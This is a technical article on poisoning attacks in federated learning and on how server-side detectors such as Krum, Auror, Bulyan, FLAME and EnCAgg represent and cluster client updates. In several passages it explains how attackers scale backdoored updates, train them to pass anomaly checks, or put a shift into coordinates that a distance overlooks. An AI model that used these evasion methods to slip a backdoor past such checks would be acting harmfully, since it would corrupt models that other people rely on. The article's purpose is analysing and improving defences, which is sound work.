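# Choosing update representations that separate malicious from honest federated clients

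## Federated learning, poisoned updates and how a detector sorts clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. A central server holds the shared model, called the global model. The clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the global model on its own records and sends back the result, and the server merges these results into the next version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the approach at Google with phones in mind, because they hold messages and photos that are useful for training but too private to collect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses, including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank.

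### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues called their algorithm federated averaging. At the start of round *t* the server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the global model $w_t$, a list of weights that often runs to millions of numbers. Client *k* trains on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and returns new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average, where *n* is the number of examples that the chosen clients hold between them:

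$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The client's update is the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Since the shares $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$, so the new model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates. Many studies of attacks instead give every client the same share, because a malicious client could otherwise lie about the size of its dataset to gain influence (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *BackFed*).

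The server never receives the training examples and cannot check how a client trained. Dao and colleagues also assume that it has no clean test data of its own, since collecting such data would defeat the purpose of federated learning. The server therefore has only one update per client to examine, and some systems hide even that. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, reveals only the combined total of the updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that nobody can then tell whether a poisoned update was included or who sent it. A detector that compares clients therefore needs a server that can read individual updates, which means the clients give up some privacy.

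### What attackers want

An honest client follows the training protocol on its real data. A malicious client is controlled by an attacker, who may tamper with its data, its training procedure or the finished update.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the global model's accuracy. One crude method is to flip the sign of the client's gradient, so that the update moves the model in the opposite direction from honest training. Label flipping is narrower, because the attacker only relabels training examples of one class as another. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) gives the example of "fraudulent" transactions marked "non-fraudulent". A backdoor is narrower still, because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, and then it gives the attacker's label. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign might make a car's vision system report a speed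 limit, or a keyboard might suggest a particular brand after a certain phrase. The attack success rate is the share of such targeted or triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label.

Backdoors are usually harder to detect than label flipping. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer explain that the backdoor attacker also trains on clean examples with their correct labels, so much of the poisoned update points in the same direction as the other clients' updates.

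The success of a backdoor attack depends heavily on the number of malicious clients. Attackers can also split a trigger among several clients, each of which learns one piece, and earlier work credited this split with making backdoors stronger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the effect of splitting from the effect of adding attackers in 875 paired training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Experiments with different poisoned-client shares (the fraction of participating clients that are malicious) are therefore hard to compare, regardless of the trigger.

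### Scaling an update, then disguising it

In an equal-weight average over 100 clients, one poisoned update has a weight of 1/100, and later honest updates soon undo its effect. The attacker can compensate by scaling up the update. Suppose the attacker wants to replace the current global model $w_t$ with a backdoored model $X$. Near the end of training the honest updates roughly cancel, so if the attacker submits $100\,(X - w_t)$, averaging divides it by 100 and the new global model is very close to $X$.

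Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on image classification and word prediction. In the image experiments, a single malicious client chosen in a single round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%. In word prediction with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious clients were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who only poisoned the training data needed 400.

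An update a hundred times too long is easy to notice, though, and a server can clip it, that is, shrink any update whose length passes a limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answered with a method they named constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains on a combined loss:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The term $L_{\text{class}}$ rewards accuracy on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The term $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ penalizes whatever the server checks, such as distance from the global model, and α sets the balance between them. After training, the attacker scales the update up to the server's limit.

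Attackers who know which quantity the server measures can train their updates to move it towards the honest range. The useful measurements are therefore those that attackers can't bring into that range without losing the backdoor. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) makes this an explicit design goal and describes the attacker's dilemma. A large poisoned-data share (the fraction of a malicious client's training examples that carry the attack) produces a strong backdoor but a conspicuous update. With a small share, the update blends in, but the backdoor is so weak that clipping and averaging can remove it.

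### The detector in four steps

Zhang and colleagues divide defences into robust aggregation, which replaces the average with something less sensitive to extremes (the median of each weight, for example), and outlier detection, which tries to find the bad updates and remove them. Detectors of the latter kind mostly share one structure:

1. Compute a representation of each update, meaning the numbers on which the detector will compare clients.
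2. Measure the distances between these representations.
3. Group the clients, or give each a score.
4. Accept, down-weight or reject each update, and average what is left.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that begins by sorting clients in four steps. The server first finds the five layers of the network in which the clients' updates disagree most in direction, and keeps only those. It then computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients, which depends on the angle between their updates and ignores their lengths. Next, it runs a clustering algorithm on these distances. Finally, it trusts the largest cluster, which must hold more than half of the clients, and treats the rest as suspects until a later stage has checked them again.

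Two clustering algorithms, k-means and HDBSCAN, recur throughout this literature. K-means requires the number of clusters in advance. It assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. HDBSCAN, according to the documentation of the hdbscan software package, looks for dense groups of points separated by sparser noise. It determines the number of clusters itself and can leave points unassigned. The scikit-learn version treats any group smaller than a set minimum, five by default, as noise.

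The choice of clustering algorithm matters when an attacker tries to manipulate the clustering. Rieger and colleagues simulated 25 malicious clients, 5 of which sent random updates as decoys. With two-group K-means, the decoys distorted the grouping, and the detector accepted the remaining poisoned updates. HDBSCAN kept the groups apart. A stricter variant, which accepts one HDBSCAN cluster and treats everything else as outliers, also rejected many honest clients.

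Trusting the largest cluster assumes that most of the clients sampled in each round are honest. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, five or more of the ten will be malicious in about one round in 40. Because a single scaled update can do serious damage, this risk is not negligible over hundreds of rounds.

The choice of representation limits how well a detector can separate malicious from honest clients. If a malicious and an honest update turn into the same numbers, the distance between them is zero and no clustering algorithm can separate them. For instance, a representation that keeps only an update's direction gives a scaled update and its unscaled original the same description. Keeping every parameter can also hide the difference between malicious and honest updates. The ResNet18 image model that Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer analysed has about 11 million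 parameters, most of them unrelated to any attack, and differences in those parameters enter every distance. Distances between very long vectors also tend to become nearly equal (distance concentration).

### Why an honest client can look like an attacker

Clients in federated learning rarely hold similar data. McMahan and colleagues note that the data on one user's phone will not represent the whole population, and call this the non-IID setting (IID means "independent and identically distributed"). Researchers usually simulate it by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α (unrelated to the α in the attacker's loss). Smaller values make each client's mix more uneven. Zhang and colleagues use 0.5, Bagdasaryan and colleagues use 0.9, and Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 across the literature. A false alarm rate measured at 0.9 is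 a poor guide to the rate at 0.2.

A clinic that sees almost only one disease sends an honest update that strengthens the model's tendency to predict that disease. A malicious client that has relabelled half its images to one target class also strengthens a single output. Both updates are far from the majority, for partly similar reasons. *GShield* (2025) attributes the difficulty of telling such updates apart to the high variance that mixed data causes among honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues go further and argue that a server should accept strange and even inaccurate models by design, since learning from unusual data is the reason for training this way.

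Some detectors instead treat clients as suspicious when their updates are too alike, on the theory that colluding attackers share a goal. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer object that this penalises honest clients with similar data. Detectors that look for outliers, by contrast, have trouble when clients' data varies.

A good representation makes the gap between honest and malicious clients large relative to the spread among honest clients. If honest clients typically lie 1 unit from their common centre and malicious clients lie 5 units from it, almost any clustering method will separate them. If the honest clients' data then become more varied and their typical distance grows to 4 units, the same attack still puts malicious clients 5 units out, but they now lie among ordinary honest outliers.

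### Four measures that can disagree

Papers mainly report four numbers. The true positive rate is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags. Attack success rate and main-task accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs) are measured on the resulting global model. An improvement in one of these numbers does not always come with an improvement in the others. The cases below all have 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

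| Case | Malicious clients rejected | Honest clients rejected | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: one scaled update slips through | 19 of 20 (95%) | 25 of 80 (31%) | could be near 100% | may stay high |
| Rieger and colleagues, CIFAR-10 images | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0% | 92.2% |
| Hypothetical: over-strict filter | 20 of 20 (100%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | about 0% | depends on whose data went missing |

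In the top row, the detector has an excellent true positive rate, but the one update it missed can replace the global model if the server does not limit the update's length. The middle row comes from a real experiment. Rieger and colleagues' defence, which inspects each model's output layer before clipping the updates, rejected no clients. The backdoor still failed, and accuracy matched that of training without an attack. With no defence, the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy fell to 84.1%. Clipping stopped the backdoor, so the result supports the defence as a whole but does not show that its representation separated malicious clients from honest ones.

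Real defences can also be over-strict. In Rieger and colleagues' word-prediction test, an older defence named FLGuard removed every poisoned update, but only 20.4% of the updates it removed were poisoned. With 10 malicious clients among 100, that means it rejected about 39 of the 90 honest clients. Main-task accuracy fell only from 22.6% to 21.7%, so a reader who looked at accuracy alone would hardly notice the rejections. Abacha and colleagues report false positive rates below 10% for their own method, against 31–32% for the nearest baseline of comparable effectiveness. With 80 honest clients, their method would wrongly flag fewer than 8, and the baseline about 25.

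A clean model does not always have an attack success rate of zero. If the test includes inputs that already belong to the target class, classifying them correctly counts as a successful attack. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the test images really were birds, the attacker's chosen label. Lian and colleagues count only triggered inputs from other classes. Ordinary mistakes can also raise the rate. In one test by Rieger and colleagues, with rare and ambiguous images as the target, the model scored 11.2% with no attack and 7.14% under attack with their defence running.

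## Raw weight differences and why distances blur in high dimensions

The simplest representation is the update itself, written as a list of numbers with one entry per weight. The server discards nothing and compares clients either by the distance between their whole lists or one weight at a time.

### Krum, Auror and the attacks they catch

Krum is the standard example of a whole-list method. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it for *n* machines of which up to *f* are Byzantine, the computing term for machines that may send anything at all. They first proved that no weighted average withstands even one such machine, because it can choose a vector that cancels everyone else's and puts the total wherever it likes. Krum therefore selects a single client's update. It scores each update $V_i$ by its squared Euclidean distances to its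 $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest } n-f-2} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

With $n = 10$ clients and an allowance for $f = 2$ attackers, each score covers the six nearest neighbours. If the score covered all clients, one attacker could send an extremely distant vector to drag the average of all the vectors away from the honest ones, and a second attacker could send exactly that average. Krum would then select the second attacker's vector, because the average has the smallest possible total of squared distances. Krum's proof requires $n$ to be larger than $2f+2$. A variant, Multi-Krum, repeats the selection and averages the updates it has picked.

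Auror, which Shen, Tople and Saxena published in 2016, works one weight at a time. It uses k-means to split the clients' values for that weight into two groups, and treats the weight as indicative if the group centres are far apart. A client that falls in the smaller group on too many indicative weights counts as malicious. Yang, Gu and He, in *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe two related methods that don't flag individual clients. One is the median of each weight, mentioned earlier. The other, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest few values of each weight and averages the rest.

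Whole-list distances expose attacks that make an update long, such as the scaling described earlier. They also expose long random updates, because a random vector in millions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so almost its whole length counts towards the distance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, tested scaling on CIFAR-10 images, with ten clients per round and one attacker in every tenth round. Scaled model replacement reached an attack success rate of 64.8% without a defence, 6.1% with Krum and 1.7% with Multi-Krum. With Krum, main-task accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.2%, because Krum discards nine of the ten updates.

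In the same experiments, a PGD (projected gradient descent) attacker limited the update's length by pulling the poisoned model back to within a fixed distance of the global model before sending it. The attack success rate was 14.4% with no defence and 66.7% with Krum. If Krum selects the poisoned update, that update becomes the round's entire change instead of a tenth of it. On handwritten digits, however, Krum held the same attack to 1%. When the attacker also used rare inputs that honest clients do not hold, neither Krum (59.2%) nor Multi-Krum (60.2%) did better than plain averaging (55.1%) on CIFAR-10.

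### Distance concentration

Many papers explain such failures by the number of dimensions. The usual reference is a 1999 paper on database search. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, considered a query point and a set of data points, with DMIN the distance from the query to the nearest data point and DMAX the distance to the farthest. Let $d_m$ be the distance in *m* dimensions, and let *p* be any fixed positive number. Their theorem has one main condition:

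$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \operatorname{var}\!\left(\frac{d_m^{\,p}}{E[d_m^{\,p}]}\right) = 0$$

If the spread of the distances shrinks to zero relative to their average as dimensions are added, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that the distance to the farthest point (DMAX) is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the distance to the nearest point (DMIN) tends to one. The two distances become practically the same.

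The relative gap between near and far points can shrink quickly as dimensions are added. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point in one dimension was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions that ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in twenty dimensions the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest.

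Huang and colleagues infer from the theorem that Euclidean distance cannot separate malicious from honest updates in a large network. That inference goes too far, because the theorem assumes that all the data points come from the same distribution, which is a fair description of honest clients compared with each other but a poor one of attackers. Beyer and colleagues list situations in which contrast survives, including data that falls into tight clusters, provided the query lies inside one of them, and data with few underlying degrees of freedom. In the simulation, points on a two-dimensional plane kept their contrast even when recorded with a hundred coordinates. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, likewise objected that the case against high-dimensional neighbours rested on "over-restrictive assumptions".

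### A worked example with 11 million weights

A simple model shows how well distance concentration hides a malicious update. Suppose every honest update equals a shared mean plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance $s^2$ in each of *d* coordinates. A malicious update has the same distribution, except that its mean is shifted by a vector of length *D*.

The difference between two honest updates has variance $2s^2$ in each coordinate. Adding up the squares over *d* coordinates gives a squared distance with mean $2s^2d$ and standard deviation $2s^2\sqrt{2d}$. Between an honest and a malicious client the mean is $2s^2d + D^2$. The attacker stands out by three standard deviations when

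$$D^2 = 3 \times 2s^2\sqrt{2d}$$

The ResNet18 model from the previous section has about 11 million weights. Squared distances between honest updates average 22 million $s^2$, with a standard deviation of only about 9,400 $s^2$. The noise in one honest update has a typical length of $s\sqrt{d}$, or about 3,317*s*.

| Coordinates | Length of one client's noise | Shift needed for three standard deviations | Shift as a share of noise length | Resulting change in distance |
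|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2*s* | 5.2*s* | 164% | +53% |
| 10,000 | 100*s* | 29*s* | 29% | +2.1% |
| 11 million | 3,317*s* | 168*s* | 5% | +0.06% |

The distances in the bottom row are tightly concentrated, and the malicious client is less than 0.1% farther away than the honest ones. It is still detectable because the honest distances vary even less. Relative to the noise, the shift that gives an attacker away shrinks as dimensions are added.

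The third column shows that attacks are harder to detect in a larger model. An attack of fixed size, say 50*s*, would be obvious among 10,000 weights but too small to notice among 11 million.

The example also depends on all honest clients being equally noisy, which is unlikely with non-IID data. If *s* varies between honest clients with a standard deviation of 10%, a client's squared noise length is 11 million $s^2$ on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 million $s^2$, and its squared distances to the others vary accordingly. This spread is over 200 times the 9,400 $s^2$ expected with equal noise, so the attacker's contribution of 28,000 $s^2$ is too small to stand out. To reach three standard deviations again, the shift must grow from 168*s* to about 2,570*s*, or 77% of the noise length, and this percentage no longer falls as the model grows.

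So outliers are hidden by irrelevant coordinates combined with differences between honest clients, not by concentration alone. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) make a similar distinction in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*. They complain that researchers lump several difficulties together under "curse of dimensionality", and they list distance concentration separately from irrelevant attributes that conceal relevant information. They also classify detection algorithms by how they handle irrelevant attributes. Methods that search subsets of the attributes address the irrelevant ones directly, while the others take account of them "implicitly at best". Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of existing defences in federated learning to the same two root causes, the number of parameters and the differences between clients' data.

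Krum's own guarantee has the same weak point. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with noise σ per coordinate, and they require

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$$

where *g* is the true gradient and η depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers. For 10 clients and 2 attackers, η works out at exactly 6. The gradient must therefore be more than six times as long as a typical client's noise, which is a severe demand late in training, when gradients shrink. Training on larger batches reduces σ. So does momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) contains a proof that momentum on the clients' side lowers the ratio of honest variance to gradient length.

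*Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a later analysis that treats clients with differing data, removes the requirement but keeps the dependence on honest spread. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them attackers, a slightly adapted Krum has a robustness coefficient of $6\,(1 + f/(n-2f))$. For 10 clients and 2 attackers, this means the squared error of the selected update, measured from the honest average, is at most 8 times the honest clients' mean squared distance from that average. The dimension *d* affects this bound only through the honest spread, which increases with every noisy weight.

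### When dropping coordinates helps

If irrelevant weights are the trouble, the obvious remedy is to remove some. Suppose that the server keeps *k* of the *d* coordinates, and that these hold a fraction φ of the attacker's squared shift. The signal falls from $D^2$ to $\varphi D^2$. The standard deviation of honest squared distances falls from $2s^2\sqrt{2d}$ to $2s^2\sqrt{2k}$. The ratio of signal to spread therefore improves only if

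$$\varphi > \sqrt{k/d}$$

If a server keeps only 1% of the weights, the attacker stands out more clearly than before only when those weights hold more than 10% of the attacker's squared shift. If they hold all of it, the attacker stands out ten times as clearly. If the server picks the 1% at random, those weights will hold about 1% of the squared shift, and a signal of three standard deviations will shrink to 0.3. The same test applies to any representation that keeps part of the update, including the last layer, which contains a tiny share of the weights and so needs to hold only a small share of the squared shift.

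Real weights do not all have the same noise, and this changes the arithmetic. If coordinate *j* has variance $\sigma_j^2$, the spread of the squared distance depends on the sum of the $\sigma_j^4$, so the noisiest coordinates dominate it. The distances then behave as if the update had an effective dimension of

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^4}$$

equally noisy coordinates. Let 1% of the 11 million weights be ten times as noisy as the others. The effective dimension drops to about 430,000. The test changes too, with $\sqrt{k/d}$ giving way to the square root of the kept coordinates' share of $\sum_j \sigma_j^4$. Discarding the noisy 1% now pays off if the remaining 99% hold just a tenth of the attacker's squared shift. Under equal noise, keeping 99% of the weights would have required them to hold 99.5% of it. Keeping only the noisy 1%, on the other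 hand, almost never pays. A rule that selects the weights with the most variation may therefore select the worst ones.

If honest clients' noise scales differ by 10%, the resulting spread grows in proportion to *k* instead of $\sqrt{k}$ once *k* is well above 200, and the condition relaxes to $\varphi > k/d$. For example, selecting 1% of the coordinates and capturing 5% of the attacker's shift would improve detection among these clients, but worsen it if their noise scales were equal. When the scales differ this way, any selection that captures more of the shift than a random one helps, although it may not help enough to reveal the attacker.

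Random projection is another way to shorten an update. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix and obtains, say, 110,000 numbers in place of 11 million. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this approximately preserves all the distances between a limited number of points. It preserves the variation among honest updates along with the attacker's shift, so it cannot make the attacker easier to distinguish. Projecting to *k* numbers also adds a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/k}$ to each squared distance. For 110,000 numbers that error is 0.43%, while the shift of 168*s* changes the squared distance by 0.13%. The signal therefore falls from three standard deviations to 0.3, as it does with randomly chosen weights.

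The projection still reduces computation. Krum must compute a distance for every pair of clients, which takes about 54 billion subtractions for 100 clients with 11 million weights each. Projecting first cuts this a hundredfold. Crude attacks remain just as easy to detect, because a hugely scaled update stands out as much after projection as before.

### The room an attacker has inside the distance

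So far the attacker's update has carried the same noise as everyone else's, but a clever attacker leaves that noise out. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) point out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that a distance cannot distinguish a small difference in every coordinate from an enormous difference in one. Honest clients' updates differ slightly in every weight, so in a model with *d* weights the Euclidean distance between them grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. An attacker can put that entire distance into a single weight.

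The attack averages the honest gradients and adds a quantity γ to one coordinate. The attacker searches for the largest γ at which the rule still selects the modified vector, and all the malicious clients submit that vector. Under Krum, submitting identical copies makes selection more likely, because the zero distance between them lowers their scores.

In the equal-noise model, the average of many honest updates has almost no noise, so its squared distance to an honest client is about $s^2d$, half the squared distance between two honest clients. An attacker who starts from this average can add a shift with a squared length of about $s^2d$ before the malicious update is any farther from honest clients than they are from each other. With 11 million weights, that is enough to move one weight by about 3,317 times its normal variation. Krum favours updates that are close to others, so it has no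 defence against one that is suspiciously close.

Inspecting each weight separately would catch this attack, because one coordinate holds all of the shift and the bar for $k=1$ in the test above is 0.03%. The same inspection would miss a shift of 168*s* spread evenly over 11 million weights, which moves each weight by only 0.05*s*. The whole-list distance would still detect that shift if honest clients are alike. Krum can therefore miss the concentrated attack that Auror catches, while Auror can miss the spread-out attack that Krum catches.

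El Mhamdi and colleagues combine the two kinds of check in Bulyan. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each weight, it averages only the values closest to the median of the selected updates. They prove that this reduces how far an attacker can shift each weight from the order of $\sqrt{d}$ to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. But Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients, so with 100 clients it tolerates 24 attackers, while Krum tolerates 48.

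Other attackers adjust to the spread of the honest clients' updates. The Min-Max attack, which Yang and colleagues analyse, pushes the malicious update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping it closer to every honest update than the two most distant honest updates are to each other. Varied data among honest clients therefore lets the attacker push further. Yang and colleagues also describe attackers who poison only the weights that honest clients seldom change, where a small shift persists and barely alters a distance computed over all the weights.

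### Manhattan against Euclidean distance

Huang and colleagues propose replacing Euclidean distance with Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of their squares. Their argument uses a lemma from *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* (Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim, 2000). For the distance with exponent *k* (1 for Manhattan, 2 for Euclidean), the gap between the farthest and the nearest point scales as $d^{1/k-1/2}$. The Manhattan gap therefore grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the Euclidean gap tends to a constant. Huang and colleagues conclude that Manhattan distance discriminates better in high dimensions.

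The comparison leaves out the size of the distances themselves. Typical Manhattan distances grow like *d* and Euclidean ones like $\sqrt{d}$. Relative to its typical distance, each gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Mirkes and Allohibi (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, found the same in experiments. All the distances they tried showed qualitatively the same concentration, and the differences between them faded as the dimension grew. Distances with small exponents had somewhat greater relative contrast, but this did not improve classification. Huang and colleagues cite this paper to justify Manhattan distance, but its results give that choice little support. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025), a theoretical treatment of exponents below one, reports that in earlier experiments switching to such exponents sometimes helped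 and sometimes did not.

Switching to Manhattan distance doesn't help under the equal-noise model either. A shift spread thinly over all the weights shows up about 6% less clearly in Manhattan distance than in Euclidean. A shift of 168*s* in a single weight raises squared Euclidean distance by three standard deviations, but it adds only about 168*s* to Manhattan distance, whose ordinary spread is around 2,800*s*. Manhattan distance has an advantage when honest noise contains occasional extreme values, which squaring exaggerates.

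Huang and colleagues' experiments point the same way. Their detector does not measure distances between clients directly. It computes the Manhattan length of each update, its Euclidean length, and the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model, and then compares these three numbers across clients. They tested the components separately on CIFAR-10:

| Measurements used | Attack success rate, scaled model replacement | Attack success rate, PGD | Attack success rate, PGD with rare inputs |
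|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan length | 0.56% | 25.56% | 64.80% |
| Euclidean length | 0.56% | 17.78% | 54.08% |
| Cosine similarity | 2.22% | 30.00% | 66.84% |
| Cosine and Euclidean | 0.56% | 16.11% | 63.78% |
| Cosine and Manhattan | 1.67% | 23.68% | 6.63% |
| All three | 0.56% | 0.56% | 3.06% |

Manhattan length alone is no better than Euclidean length against any of the three attacks, but it is valuable in combination with other measurements. One plausible reason is that the two lengths together indicate how concentrated an update is. Of two updates with equal Euclidean length, the one that spreads its change over more weights has the greater Manhattan length, so an attacker who controls only the Euclidean length leaves a trace in the Manhattan length. The way the measurements are combined also matters. Huang and colleagues rescale them by their covariance in each round. When they divided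 by the maximum instead, the attack success rate in the hardest case rose from 3.06% to 62.24%.

### Clustering in two dimensions

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shortens each update with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which clients differ most. It keeps only the top two, so each client becomes a point on a plane. DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, then groups the points. The server must know a few clients that are certainly honest. It derives the clustering radius from the distances between them and uses them to identify the honest cluster. A small generator network adds artificial points around the edge of that cluster so that honest clients just outside it can join in a second round of clustering. The server then averages the full updates of the accepted clients.

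PCA adapts to the data, so it can capture far more of the attacker's shift than a random projection can. When 10% of 20 clients ran untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, EnCAgg kept accuracy at 81.0% against an attack of many small perturbations and at 80.6% against Min-Max, while plain averaging fell to 37.1% and 43.3%. Krum lost little accuracy, with 73.3% and 71.4%, but it reached only 73.5% with no attack, compared with 82.0% for averaging. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg stayed above 80% and Krum dropped to about 17%.

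The known honest clients probably account for much of the advantage when 60% of clients are malicious, because no method that trusts the majority can work in that case. The shortening itself contributed less. When Zhang and colleagues removed PCA in a news-recommendation task with 10% malicious clients, performance fell by about 0.7 points. PCA also finds the directions of greatest variation, whatever the source of that variation. In the model with 10% differences in noise scale, the noisiest honest client would determine the leading direction, and the attacker with a shift of 168*s* would hardly influence it.

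An attacker can also hide in the directions that PCA discards. Zhang and colleagues bound the damage: a malicious update that looks close to an honest one on the plane has a true squared distance of at most

$$\gamma^2\varepsilon^2 + 2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$$

where ε is the clustering radius, γ a limit on how far accepted points may lie from known honest ones, and $\lambda_2$ the variance along the second direction. With 20 clients and 11 million weights, the factor in front of $\lambda_2$ is about 418 million. The bound can be much tighter, since 20 clients can differ in at most 19 directions, and this cuts the factor to 646. Even so, the attacker's room remains proportional to the variation among the clients.

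Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge of the method, who kept the poisoned update near an honest one on the PCA plane and put the harmful part at right angles to that plane. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg retained 94.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the best competing method. The attack is limited because a large shift shared by many attackers becomes one of the directions of greatest variance, so it shows up on the PCA plane.

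## Comparing update directions with cosine distance

Euclidean distance mixes how far a client moved the model with the direction in which it moved it. Length is the less reliable of the two. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that it depends on settings such as the client's learning rate, which the server does not control, and that an attacker can change it at will. Cosine distance ignores length. For two updates *u* and *v* it is

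$$c(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for updates that point the same way, 1 for updates at right angles, and 2 for opposite updates. If a client multiplies *u* by a positive number *a*, both the product $u \cdot v$ and the length $\|u\|$ scale by *a*, so the factor cancels and the distance stays the same. A negative factor turns a distance *x* into $2-x$, so sign flipping remains visible.

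Scaling an update doesn't change its cosine distance from other updates, so detectors that use this distance usually clip lengths as well. *FLAME* (2021), a defence against backdoors, takes the median length of all clients' updates and shrinks any longer update to that median. The median includes rejected clients, so it stays within the range of honest lengths as long as more than half the clients are honest. Unlike a fixed limit, it also falls as honest updates get shorter during training.

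### Whole models or updates

The cosine distance between two clients depends heavily on whether the server compares their updates or their whole local models. Suppose that the global model *w* has length 100, and that two clients send updates of length 1, at right angles to *w* and to each other. The cosine distance between the updates is 1. The whole local models have an inner product of 10,000 and squared lengths of 10,001, so their distance is 1 − 10,000/10,001, or about 0.0001. Even if the two updates were exactly opposite, the whole models would be only about 0.0002 apart.

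Whole models also lose the scale invariance. For short updates at right angles to *w*, the distance between the models is approximately

$$\frac{\|u_1 - u_2\|^2}{2\,\|w\|^2}$$

which is the squared Euclidean distance between the updates, divided by a constant. If one of the two clients scales its update by ten, the distance rises from 0.0001 to 0.005. A cosine between whole models thus brings back the sensitivity to length that cosine distance should remove.

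Cosine distance between updates is easy to confuse with cosine distance between whole local models. The text of *FLAME* describes angles between updates and argues that scaling an update does not change them, but its pseudocode passes whole local models to the cosine function. *FLAIRS* (2023), an implementation of the same defence on reprogrammable chips, uses the clients' "differential vectors", meaning their updates. Other detectors compare each client with a single reference instead of with other clients. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server trains its own update and compares every client's update with it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) introduces AlignIns, which takes the cosine between each update and the global model.

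| Vector from the client | What the server compares it with | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Other clients' whole models | *FLAME* (pseudocode) |
| Whole model | Global model | Huang and colleagues |
| Update | Other clients' updates | *FLAIRS* |
| Update, five selected layers | Other clients' updates | Abacha and colleagues |
| Update | Global model | Xu and colleagues |
| Update | The server's own update | *FLTrust* |
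| Output-layer update | Other clients' output-layer updates | Fung and colleagues, *GShield* |
| Output-layer bias changes | Other clients' bias changes | Rieger and colleagues |

### Why honest updates are nearly at right angles

The cosine between two independent random directions in *d* dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages $1/d$. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of such angles and makes precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) also gives $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the typical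 size of the cosine.

The cosine between two unrelated directions is typically 0.0003 in magnitude over 11 million weights, but about 0.32 over the ten output biases of a ten-class model. Two unrelated clients can therefore easily look moderately alike or moderately opposed when compared only on those biases.

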